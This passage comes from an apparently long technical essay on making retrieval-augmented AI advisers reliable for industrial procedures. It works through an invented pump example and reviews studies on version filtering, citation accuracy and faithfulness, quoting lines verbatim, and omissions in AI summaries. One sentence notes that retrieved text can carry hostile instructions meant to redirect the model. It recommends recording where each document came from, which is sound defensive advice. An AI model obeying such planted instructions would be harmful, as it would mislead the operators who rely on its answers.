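A more reliable method is to keep revision 7 out of the prompt. The register already holds what the search needs for this, and a program can apply it without any judgement about meaning. For a question asked about time $t$, equipment $u$ and task $a$, the eligible documents are

$$D(t,u,a)=\{\,d : \text{start}_d \le t < \text{end}_d,\;\; u \in \text{scope}_d,\;\; a \in \text{tasks}_d \,\}.$$

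The system reads the register, forms this set and only then searches within it. For the operator's question in October 2026, the set contains revision 8 and TI-31 but not revision 7, whose period ended on 1 June. For the investigator's question about 14 April, the same rule admits revision 7 and excludes the other two. The system then uses similarity to find step 4.2 among the other steps.

The system should filter out withdrawn revisions before it searches, because a search returns a fixed number of results. OP-114, for example, has had eight revisions. If the system takes the five closest chunks and then deletes the withdrawn ones, all five could be step 4.2 from revisions 3 to 7, and nothing would remain.

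In *VersionRAG* (October 2025), Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst tested a version-aware system on 100 questions they wrote about 34 documents from open-source software projects, including several versions of the Node.js documentation. The system arranges documents, versions and changes in a graph, classifies each question by type, and limits the search to one version where the question requires it. It answered 90% of the questions correctly, against 58% for plain RAG with the same model. Of the 20 questions about the content of a specific version, it answered all correctly and plain RAG answered 11.

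Another 40 questions asked for content without naming a version, and on those plain RAG got 35 right and the new system 36. The rest of the gain came from questions about which versions exist and what changed between them, which a list of revisions helps answer. The new system was weakest on changes that no changelog recorded, where it found six out of ten.

These results deserve some caution because Huwiler and colleagues built both the system and the benchmark, and the three models they used, the best of them DeepSeek-R1 70B, are now old. The filter also depends on a language model correctly extracting the title and version from the first pages of each document. When Llama 3 8B did the indexing, accuracy was at most 74%, even when a stronger model handled the questions. Huwiler and colleagues warn that the method may fail if the version appears only in the file name, which is common in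 engineering archives. A plant with a document register can avoid having a model extract this information.

Cymbler and colleagues come closer to that situation, because the French state publishes start and end dates for every version of every article. They collected 32,436 versions and wrote 209 questions whose answers depended on a date. Their system first finds the article and then looks up the version valid on that date. They ran 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

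| What the model had | Mean share correct |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| Articles found by search, in the version valid on the date | 98.3% |

The second figure is low largely because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions whose answer was missing from the current text, with one exception, so it doesn't measure the error rate of legal assistants in general. The third is more informative. For this kind of question, a correct register improves accuracy much more than a better model does. All 11 models scored above 95%, and the weakest, the small open model Gemma 3 27B, was only about four points behind GPT-5.5. With the wrong version in the prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 8%.

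*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) supports the same design with 312 questions about statutes. Its system extracts an "as-of" date from the question and searches only the law valid on that date. It outperformed every method without this filter, and two different ways of searching within the filtered set did about equally well. When questions required combining several provisions, the models still had trouble reasoning, even when they had the right texts.

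### How far to trust each kind of source

Some designs rate how far each source can be trusted instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives each source a starting trust value based on its type. The right-hand column below adds what the invented plant might let each class of source do.

| Class of source | Xu's starting value | Possible role for P-12 |
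|---|---|---|
| Official database | 0.95 | Shows that P-13 is out for repair |
| Policy document | 0.90 | Can govern within its scope |
| Technical document | 0.85 | Explains why seal water matters |
| Wiki page | 0.75 | Points to the approved text |
| Email, meeting notes | 0.50, 0.45 | Report facts that someone must confirm |
| Chat message | 0.30 | As for email |
| Unknown | 0.20 | None |

Xu's search adds up four weighted signals: similarity (35%), timeliness (25%), trust (25%) and links to other documents (15%). In a synthetic test on versions of company policies, this cut the share of outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3%, which still leaves about one answer in eight outdated.

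Some outdated text gets through because higher similarity to the question can outweigh lower trust. A policy document scores 0.15 higher in trust than a wiki page, but this adds less than 0.04 to its total, so the wiki page ranks higher if its similarity score is greater by 0.11. The timeliness score can also favor outdated text. With Xu's default settings, it halves every 30 days for a valid document and drops to a fixed 0.05 for an expired one. After about 130 days, a procedure in force therefore scores lower on timeliness than a withdrawn one. Xu offers the weights as defaults to be tuned, but a plant would do better to decide first which documents are eligible and use the weights only to rank those.

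Trust classes are still useful if they determine what a source may be used for. An email can't change the stop limit, however well it matches the question. But it may be the first written sign that P-13 is back in service, and the operator could miss this if the system discarded all email. It makes sense to show the email separately from the procedures, with its class and date, as information to confirm by calling maintenance.

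### What the filter misses

A filter applies the register exactly, including any errors in it, and has no control over text that bypasses it. The most common fault is a stale index. For example, if the head of operations withdraws revision 7 on a Monday but the search index copies the register only on Sundays, the filter will treat revision 7 as in force for another six days.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found something similar in commercial web search. The researchers changed pages on a server they controlled and asked AI search services follow-up questions about them. OpenAI's service quoted the old version in about 60% of the follow-ups, even though it had fetched the new one while answering the same question. Anthropic's never did, and xAI's did in 2% of the follow-ups in one of the tests. The pattern looks like a common caching technique, in which a program answers from a stored copy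 while it refreshes that copy in the background. So even if a plant's log shows that the system opened revision 8, the answer may have come from an older one.

The system also has to check the register's mark when it reads a record, because the record may have been revoked since it was filed. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines whether five memory stores for AI agents stop returning a record once it is marked invalid. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that a search which indexes the whole storage layer, including version history, may return superseded texts alongside current ones. The safest arrangement is to index only what the register lists and to check each passage's status again just before it enters the prompt.

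Uncontrolled copies are harder to find. The filter excludes a PDF of revision 7 in a shared folder because the PDF has no entry in the register. But a training presentation that is approved and in force might still have a slide that reads "stop P-12 below 2.5 bar". The presentation passes every test, so the filter admits the old limit with it. When revision 8 took effect, someone should have searched for every document that repeated the old limit.

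Software can help with that search. *GVD* compares two documents rule by rule, checking how much of each appears in the other, and treats them as versions of one document only if both shares are high. To find copied limits, a plant would instead look for cases where most of a short slide appears in OP-114 but very little of OP-114 appears in the slide.

The search may miss a temporary change even after it passes the filter. TI-31 is in force and covers P-12, but if its text is about the repair of P-13 and never mentions seal water or pressure, it will rank low for a question about both. Similarity ranking can't fix this, but if the register records that TI-31 modifies OP-114, the system can add TI-31 whenever it retrieves any step of OP-114. TI-31 also ends when P-13 returns to service, which a date comparison can't detect, so somebody has to close the register entry at that point.

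If the metadata is wrong, the filter can hide the correct revision. Ahmed and colleagues tested a milder tool, which ranks recent documents higher. With accurate dates, it reduced the share of answers overturned by outdated documents, by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain became small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document. A strict filter can do more harm because it removes documents from the results entirely. If a clerk enters the effective date of revision 8 as 1 June 2027, the right procedure disappears from every search until then, and no operator will notice unless the system reports that it found no revision of OP-114 in force. Software can easily detect gaps and overlaps between successive revisions, and a plant should check for them every night.

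Even when the register is correct, the meaning of a provision may have changed. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* notes that the binding interpretation of a provision can shift without any amendment to its text. In a plant, the engineering department might issue a memo stating that "below 3.0 bar" refers to the average over one minute. The text and dates of OP-114 would stay the same, but an answer based on them alone would be incomplete.

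Many of the limits in a technical manual are in tables. Immordino and colleagues found that ordinary extraction often loses the link between a cell and its footnote. This can reverse a rule, for example when a table gives 2.5 bar for P-12 and the footnote adds "only with P-13 available". They photographed each table and had ChatGPT 5.2 write a title, a prose explanation, a summary and keywords. They told it to include all notes and units and not to guess. People then divided the results into chunks and linked them to the surrounding sections.

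This keeps the footnote, but it puts model-written text into a collection that the next model will use as an authoritative source. Before each rewritten table enters the index, someone has to compare it with the original. The answer should also link to the original page, because an operator needs the plant's exact wording.

Retrieved text can also contain hostile instructions for the model. Bilal and colleagues warn of such attacks delivered through the prompt, so the register should record where each document came from and who added it.

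### Measuring the search

A plant can measure all this before it lets operators rely on the system. It needs a set of test questions for which an expert has marked the right passage. Hit@k is the share of questions for which that passage is among the first $k$ results. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also takes account of how high the passage comes:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

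$Q$ is the set of questions, and a question counts as zero if the search never returns the right passage. Suppose the right passage comes first for three of four questions and fifth for the other. Then Hit@1 is 75%, Hit@5 is 100%, and the MRR is $(1+1+1+\tfrac15)/4 = 0.80$.

Immordino and colleagues report exactly those figures for questions that paraphrased the regulation. A rate of 75% is impossible with the five passages they say they tested, but all their search results are consistent with four passages and twelve questions. For instance, the overall Hit@1 of 83.3% is ten out of twelve. One passage probably dropped out of the test.

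| Phrasing | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | MRR | Grounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the regulation | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Paraphrase | 75% | 100% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Reworked question | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 50% |

If there were four passages, "75%" for the reworked questions means that the search missed one passage once, which is far too little to estimate a rate from. It is still plausible that the search does worse on reworked questions, and this matters in a control room, where someone is more likely to ask "seal's a bit low on twelve, okay to leave it?" than to quote OP-114. In the failed case, looking further down the list did not help, because the passage was not among the first ten results.

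The last column covers what happened after the search. Immordino and colleagues called an answer grounded if the retrieved text supported every sentence and the citations backed the claims. The grounded, unsupported and incomplete shares should total 100%, but they add up to 50%, 50% and 75% for the three phrasings, so some answers are missing from the table or fell outside its categories. When the search was weak, the answers tended to leave out the conditions, exceptions and thresholds that determine how a passage applies.

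Both metrics can also count the wrong revision as correct. If the test set identifies the right passage only as "OP-114, step 4.2", a search that returns that step from revision 7 scores a hit. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends that designers of legal tests fix the target date, jurisdiction and period of validity in advance, and a plant can do the same with its register. The metrics also count only the first correct passage for each question. Suppose the search returns step 4.2 of revision 8 first, step 4.5 third and TI-31 fourteenth. Hit@10 is 100% and the MRR is 1, but the top ten results omit TI-31's instruction to keep the pump running. A stricter test passes a question only if the results include every passage the expert marked.

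Repeating a question can't replace such a test. In a second experiment, Immordino and colleagues had the assistant classify planned drone flights on four points, such as the likely regulatory pathway and the initial risk in the air. They ran each case ten times and took the majority answer. The category stayed the same in 91.7% of runs on average, though the wording of the explanations varied a lot. The majority answer was right 81.8% of the time.

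These tables have the same problem as the others. With five flights, the accuracy on any one point should be a multiple of 20%, but the tables report 66.6% and 80.3%. The comparison between stability and accuracy is still usable. On air risk, the assistant repeated its category in 96.7% of runs but was only about 80% accurate, so some of its stable answers were wrong. It was least accurate on the regulatory pathway, which depends most on interpretation. Comparing runs can show that a model's answers are unstable, but not that the documents it works from contain an error. If the index still holds revision 7, all ten runs may well return 2.5 bar.

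## Exact citations and what they prove

Even when the search returns the right passages, the operator sees only an answer with references. An exact citation identifies the document, revision and passage a reader needs to check one claim. For example, "OP-114, revision 8, step 4.2" takes the operator directly to the right step, while "See OP-114" is too broad to count as exact because the operator would have to search the whole procedure.

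A good citation has four properties, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

| Property | A failure for P-12 | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists | A reference to revision 9 of OP-114 | A look-up in the register |
| The quotation is correct | Step 4.2 with "2.0 bar" in place of "3.0 bar" | A comparison of two pieces of text |
| The passage supports the claim | "Stop P-12 at once", with a reference to step 4.2 | A reader's judgement |
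| The model used the passage | The model had its answer from training and looked for a match afterwards | An experiment on the system |

For every answer, a program can check in a fraction of a second that the cited source exists and that the quoted wording matches it. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires a reader, or a second model in the reader's place. Nobody can tell from reading the answer whether the model used the source to produce it.

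### Real documents, correct quotations

Models can invent references. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a trial in which a GPT and a Gemini model drafted updates to a guideline on a type of lymphoma. Reviewers found 12 nonexistent studies in GPT's drafts and 15 places where GPT had extracted the wrong data from a study. An advisory system with a closed collection can keep out invented studies, because its program can reject any reference that isn't in the register, but catching wrongly extracted data requires a different check.

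Conversely, a bad reference doesn't prove that the claim is false. *Prompt matters* (2024) tested chatbots on questions about a urological disease and recorded separately whether a cited source was real and whether it contained the information. The reviewers found all four combinations, including links that led to a different page from the one named but one that still contained the information.

The strongest models now quote sources almost perfectly. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the same guideline sections and was told to attach a short, word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program then compared the quotations with the sections. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, but only 69% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model,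 did.

The program ignored differences in capitals and formatting, and it allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Allowing the ellipsis would be risky in a plant. Suppose OP-114 put its rule in one sentence: "Below 3.0 bar, start P-13 and then stop P-12." The quotation "Below 3.0 bar … stop P-12" would pass, although it omits the instruction to start P-13 first, which makes the stop safe.

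### Counting support

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{supporting citations}}{\text{all citations}}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{claims with a supporting citation}}{\text{all claims}}$$

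Suppose the system gives the P-12 operator an answer with five claims:

| Claim | Citation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| P-12 must stop below 3.0 bar | OP-114, revision 8, step 4.2 | Yes |
| P-13 must start before P-12 stops | OP-114, revision 8, step 4.5 | Yes |
| P-13 is out for repair | TI-31 | Yes |
| P-12 may run for another ten minutes | OP-114, revision 8, step 4.2 | No |
| Low seal-water pressure wears the seal | None | None |

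Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. Real systems have produced similar figures. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, in which 74.5% of citations supported their sentence and 51.5% of sentences had full support. Those products are long out of date, but the results show why a buyer should ask for both precision and recall.

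Trivial citations can raise both precision and recall. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of an answer about a novel that cites three documents for the book's title, which was already in the question. If the P-12 answer also claimed "P-12 is a cooling pump" and gave two correct references, precision would rise to 83% and recall to 67%. The operator would be no better off, and the answer would still include the ten-minute grace period.

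Neither measure accounts for omissions. An answer that consists only of "P-12 must stop below 3.0 bar", with a reference to step 4.2, scores 100% on both, even though it omits TI-31 and the need to start P-13 first.

### How often the cited passage falls short

The best measurements of whether cited sources support a model's statements come from medicine. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce SourceCheckup, a program in which a language model judges whether each source supports the statement it accompanies. They ran it on seven models, 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statement and source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the response. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements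 were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

The judge makes mistakes too. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), an earlier version of the work, the GPT-4 judge agreed with doctors 88% of the time. Judging errors could therefore explain a gap of a few points between two models, but not a failure rate of 30%.

For an operator, the share of answers that are fully supported matters more than the share of statements that are supported, because one bad line in a set of instructions can cause harm. If each claim has a 97% chance of being supported and the chances are independent, an answer with ten claims is fully supported only 74% of the time.

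Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter test than Wu and colleagues. Their judge, also a language model, saw the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the rest of the source. A claim counted only if the quotations alone supported every part of it. The table follows the claims of five models through the successive checks:

| Model | Claims with a citation | With a correct quotation | With full support | After a search for better quotations |
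|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Opus 5 made no quotation errors, but its quotations fully supported fewer than four in ten of its claims and partly supported nearly all the rest. For the pump, a typical case would be the claim "P-12 must stop below 3.0 bar once P-13 is running", with only step 4.2 quoted as evidence. The claim is a fair reading of the procedure, but the quotation supports only half of the claim. Longer claims explain only part of the shortfall.

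The last column shows that much of the problem is poor choice of quotation. Zhang and colleagues searched the sections each model had read for other quotations that would fully support the claim, and found them for another 316 of Opus 5's 658 claims. For about 13% of its claims, the quotation was genuine but the search found no full support. These are the claims an operator should worry about, because a genuine quotation makes them look as well supported as the others.

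These figures do not show a decline since SourceCheckup, because the two tests used different standards. Wu and colleagues gave credit if any part of the cited source supported the statement, while Zhang and colleagues required the quotation to support the statement on its own. The newer test was also easier in one respect, because GPT-4o mini wrote its questions from the guidelines and the answer was therefore always in the collection.

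A passage can fully support an answer and still be the wrong passage to follow. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. For example, the withdrawn revision 7 of OP-114 fully supports the wrong answer about P-12.

### Citations attached after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and look for references afterwards. Others retrieve documents, write an answer from them, and then run a separate search for something to cite. In both designs, the citation can't show where the answer came from, because it was chosen after the answer was written. Wallat and colleagues consider it more promising for the model to write the answer and citations together, though this doesn't guarantee that the citations show where the answer came from.

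Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the cited document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. For example, a model that knows Germany's capital from training can cite a document that reads "the capital of Germany is Berlin". The citation is correct but not faithful, because the document did not influence the answer. The same model might also cite a page on Berlin's nightlife simply because it contains the word "Berlin".

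To find out whether this happens, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They collected its cited answers to questions people had typed into a search engine. Then they took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it without context at the end of another document, and asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should ignore the pasted phrase.

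When its new answer repeated the phrase, Command R+ often didn't cite the altered document. It cited random documents 12% of the time, documents it had rated relevant but hadn't cited before 57% of the time, and documents it had cited for something else 55% of the time.

The experiment shows that the model placed its citations partly by matching words. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but the test doesn't quite establish this. The model may have taken the answer from the original passage, then added a citation to the altered document because that document now contained the same phrase. They also tested only a compressed version of one 2024 model and acknowledge that other models need testing.

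An operator needs a true answer, and where the model got it seems to make no difference for a single claim that a passage fully supports. The origin matters more when the evidence is mixed. A model that is already biased towards "keep running" can find TI-31 and cite it correctly, and one biased towards "stop" can cite step 4.2 just as correctly. In either case, every citation would pass a check, but the operator would see only half of the evidence.

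The source of an answer also matters when documents change. If the 3.0 bar in an answer comes from the model's training, a new revision with a different limit may not change the answer. According to Wallat and colleagues, if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on other evidence. To test this, a plant engineer could put a copy of OP-114 with a limit of 3.4 bar into a test system and ask about P-12. If the answer is still 3.0 bar and cites step 4.2, the model did not base its answer on that step.

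### Selecting lines instead of writing them

In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) propose a four-step method that stops the model from writing any of the text the user sees. They developed it for British hospital guidelines.

1. *Choose a guideline.* The model receives the question and a list of guidelines, and returns exactly one of them.
2. *Number the lines.* A program puts a number in front of every line of that guideline.
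3. *Select.* The model reads the numbered text and ends its response with the numbers of the relevant lines, for example "12-18".
4. *Print.* Ordinary code looks up those lines in the stored guideline and displays them.

If step 4.2 were line 31 of OP-114 and step 4.5 were line 34, the model would return "31, 34" and the operator would read both steps exactly as they appear in OP-114. The model never types the limit, so it can't miscopy 3.0 bar as 2.0. The printing code has to discard anything the model writes before the numbers, because the prompt allows such text.

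Ive and colleagues tested the method on 96 questions about acute care at University College London Hospital. The guidelines were short, averaging 746 words. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers, and compared line selection with two other prompts. One told the model to copy the relevant sentences exactly, and the other asked for the smallest safe set of sentences.

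The scores compare the words of each output with those of a reference answer. Word recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the output contains, and word precision is the share of the output's words that are in the reference. Citation recall and precision instead count claims and citations.

| Method | Word recall | Word precision | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line selection | 0.94 | 0.54 | 109 words |
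| Prompted copying | 0.83 | 0.79 | 45 words |
| Smallest safe set | 0.80 | 0.74 | 45 words |

Line selection recovered more of the reference answer than copying did, but it printed more than twice as much text, and almost half of that text was outside the reference. Qwen, a smaller model, showed the same pattern, with a recall of 0.90 for line selection and 0.81 for copying.

The prompts probably explain part of this result. Ive and colleagues describe line selection as a search for the minimal set of lines, but in the prompt they print, they ask for the maximum number of relevant lines and tell the model to include a line when in doubt. In the copying prompt, the stated preference is for the minimum that fully answers the question. A model that follows these instructions will produce longer answers with higher recall under the line-selection prompt, whether it returns numbers or text. To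 isolate the effect of the numbers, someone would have to run both methods with the same instruction.

The reference answers may also favour line selection, because the clinicians built them by selecting lines from the guidelines. On 50 questions from another trust, in Somerset, where clinicians wrote the reference answers freely, line selection had a recall of 0.57 and copying 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. The Somerset guidelines were also about four times as long, which may partly explain the smaller gap. When the system first narrowed the text to the most relevant sections, the gap widened to 0.65 against 0.52.

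Three clinicians, all of them co-authors, also judged the 96 answers against the original guidelines:

| Rating | Line selection | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the question | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The best evidence for line selection is that the clinicians found no major omissions in 96 answers. They did not see the reference answers, so this finding doesn't depend on them. But the sample is small, and the true rate of major omissions could be as high as about 3%. The ratings are also somewhat subjective. On the 12 questions that all three clinicians rated, they all agreed about completeness in six and about relevance in three, though they mostly differed by one category.

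The prompt for the smallest safe set had the worst result for major omissions, which occurred in 16 of its 96 answers even though it told the model to label sentences as safety-critical where appropriate. For pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the output gave the main drug treatment but left out the stomach-protecting drug that the guideline prescribes with it. Every sentence came directly from the guideline, but the treatment was incomplete. A model asked about P-12 in the same way could easily return only step 4.2, since it is the shortest text that answers the question.

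For long national guidelines, another design often recovered more of the reference answer. One model call drafts an answer from memory, and a second finds guideline sentences that support, extend or correct the draft. This resembles attaching citations afterwards, except that the user sees the guideline's sentences and not the draft. Drafting first seems to help the model find passages scattered through a long text, but a wrong draft may steer the search towards the wrong part of the guideline.

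Line selection clearly helps smaller models, which often misquote. It helps less with models that quote as accurately as Opus 5, since a program can compare their quotations with the source and reject the few that don't match. That check gives the same guarantee about the wording as line selection.

### Exact text that still misleads

Ive and colleagues claim that line selection "eliminates hallucination". This is true of the text on the screen as long as the code prints only stored lines. It is true even under the strict definition for advisory work, because every line is part of a source. However, the method can't guarantee that these are the lines the user needs.

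The choice of guideline is the weakest point. The prompt requires the model to pick the closest guideline even if none fits the question, so the model cannot report that the collection lacks an answer. The London guidelines have separate documents for high and low levels of both potassium and calcium. If the model confuses high with low, a doctor gets an accurate quotation about the opposite condition. The four irrelevant answers in the clinicians' review show that an exact quotation can fail to answer the question, though Ive and colleagues don't identify what caused them.

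Restricting the system to one document is also a problem for a plant. Ive and colleagues defend the restriction for acute medicine, where a question usually concerns a single diagnosis and the guideline often has its own section for special groups of patients. For P-12, the system would quote either OP-114 or TI-31, never both. The quotation would be correct, but the operator would not learn that another valid document gives the opposite instruction.

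A partial quotation can mislead even when it comes from the right document. If the model picks OP-114, revision 8, and returns only line 31, the document exists, the wording is exact, and the passage supports the claim that P-12 must stop. But the operator doesn't learn from that line that P-13 must start first.

A plant can reduce this risk outside the model. Whoever maintains the register could mark steps 4.2 to 4.5 as a block, so the code prints all of them whenever the model selects one. This makes answers longer, and in an emergency the operator may not read to the end. Printing the whole block still seems better for conditions and warnings, because the operator can't recover a line that isn't on the screen.

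Tables and flowcharts need separate treatment, since Ive and colleagues worked only with text. In one of the minor omissions in their study, an answer about discharging patients with a kidney stone left out the stone's size and position, which the guideline gives in a table.

### What readers do with citations

All of this assumes that someone looks at the citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect people's trust in answers. They recruited 303 participants online, who each typed in ten of their own questions and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant web pages or random ones from other people's questions.

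Participants trusted answers more when they came with citations. Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five could be due to chance. Even the relevant citations had played no part in producing the answers, because the researchers found them afterwards by running ChatGPT's text through a search engine.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their regression suggests that this effect is weak. Citations raised the trust rating by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when they were random, which leaves about 0.13 over no citations. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09, so a gain that small could well be chance. The evidence that people trust relevant citations more than random ones is much stronger.

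Participants checked a citation, by moving the mouse over it to see its web address, for just under 10% of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976), although 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less, and those who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than if it had no citation. This doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because participants chose when to check, and people who already doubt an answer are more likely to look at its source, as the researchers' theory also predicts. People who came across a random citation didn't trust later answers any less.

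The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and an operator who can damage a pump may check more often. Interviews with doctors suggest that professionals can still check the source without reading the cited passage. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands described judging an answer by how reliable its sources were, and said that references gave them a sense of security. For P-12, an operator who checked this way would stop at the name OP-114. A citation link that opened the procedure at step 4.2, with the surrounding steps visible, would at least show step 4.5 to anyone who clicked it.

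## Summaries and what they leave out

To check a quotation, an operator compares one passage with its source. Checking a summary takes longer, because its most common fault is something it leaves out. Suppose the day shift writes these six entries about P-12 in its log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 06:10 | P-12 seal water at 3.2 bar, falling |
| 07:25 | Changed filter on seal-water line, no effect |
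| 08:40 | P-13 still out of service, new bearing not delivered |
| 10:05 | P-12 seal water at 2.9 bar |
| 11:30 | Gauge at the pump agrees with control room |
| 13:15 | P-12 seal water at 2.6 bar, maintenance to check supply valve tomorrow |

A language model turns them into a handover note for the evening shift:

> Seal-water pressure on P-12 fell from 3.2 to 2.6 bar. A new filter made no difference. The gauge at the pump matches the control room reading. Maintenance will check the supply valve tomorrow.

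All four sentences are true and could have correct citations, but the note omits the 08:40 entry and gives no sign that an entry is missing. An evening operator who knows OP-114 will see 2.6 bar, decide to stop P-12, and go to start a standby pump that is missing its bearing.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | What goes wrong | In the log | In the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The summary states something the source doesn't contain | No entry | "Seal inspected, no leak" |
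| Omission | The summary leaves out something the reader needs | "P-13 still out of service" | Nothing |
| Lost qualification | A doubt, condition or plan becomes a fact | "Supply valve may be sticking" | "Supply valve is sticking" |
| Merged records | A fact about one thing moves to another | "P-11 bearing at 85 °C" | "P-12 bearing at 85 °C" |
| False generalisation | One observation becomes a general claim | "P-12 ran two hours at 2.6 bar, no leak" | "P-12 doesn't leak at 2.6 bar" |

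Most studies call invented statements hallucinations, and some also use the word for other false statements. An omission is the only one of these errors that gives the reader no sentence to check against the log.

Commercial products make such errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 medical consultations through three AI scribes, programs that draft a clinician's note from a conversation. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. One note listed a heart tracing as done when the clinician had not yet arranged it, and another attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis but kept the advice that followed from it.

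The scribes also filled gaps with invented details. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note gave it as Gemzar, the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Invented details can also spread beyond the summary, as when an NHS summary recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it.

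### How often summaries go wrong

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes on 25 primary-care consultations using 18 set-ups, which produced 450 notes. Fifty doctors took part in the review. Two checked each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences, and the notes omitted relevant content from 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences.

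These percentages understate the difference, because the transcripts have almost four times as many sentences as the notes. The average note contained 0.4 inventions and 3.8 omissions. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that inventions were more often serious: 44% of them could have changed the diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were still more serious omissions (286) than serious inventions (84).

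That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 hospital admissions. For each summary, their program listed the ten missing sentences it ranked most important, and two doctors reviewed them independently. On average, at least one doctor considered 5.6 of the ten meaningful omissions. The number would be lower if both doctors had to agree, but the summaries may have omitted other things that weren't among the ten.

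Lin and colleagues also cite feedback from doctors who used AI summaries of patient records. In comments on 147 summaries, the doctors mentioned 46 omissions and only five hallucinations. They reported only what they noticed, so these counts aren't error rates, and they probably missed more omissions than hallucinations.

The census of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues seems at first to contradict this pattern, because omissions made up only 23% of the errors. In earlier audits by human reviewers, they made up between 54% and 86%. The census covered 565 notes from June and August 2026, and 31.3% of them had at least one verified error. The vendors don't disclose which models they use.

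Much of this difference may come from what reviewers count as an error. In the census, one AI model proposed possible errors, two models tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. When Fox and colleagues replaced the reviewing model's strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes judged to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

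A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine. Either the 31.3% figure is too low, or clinicians tend to accept any error they are asked to check.

Published figures are hard to compare for this reason. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also notes that only one of 30 studies in a recent review analysed the risk to patients. A buyer who receives an error rate should ask what the reviewers counted as an error.

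Comparisons with human writers give mixed results. Physicians' notes scored higher than a model's for completeness (4.16 against 4.00 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06) in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024). Blinded raters scored a model's one-line summaries higher than physicians' for both accuracy and completeness in *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 preprint.

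Notes written by people are also far from complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed materially from its transcript. A person's handover note about P-12 might therefore also omit P-13, but the person who wrote it would probably remember the omitted bearing if the evening operator asked.

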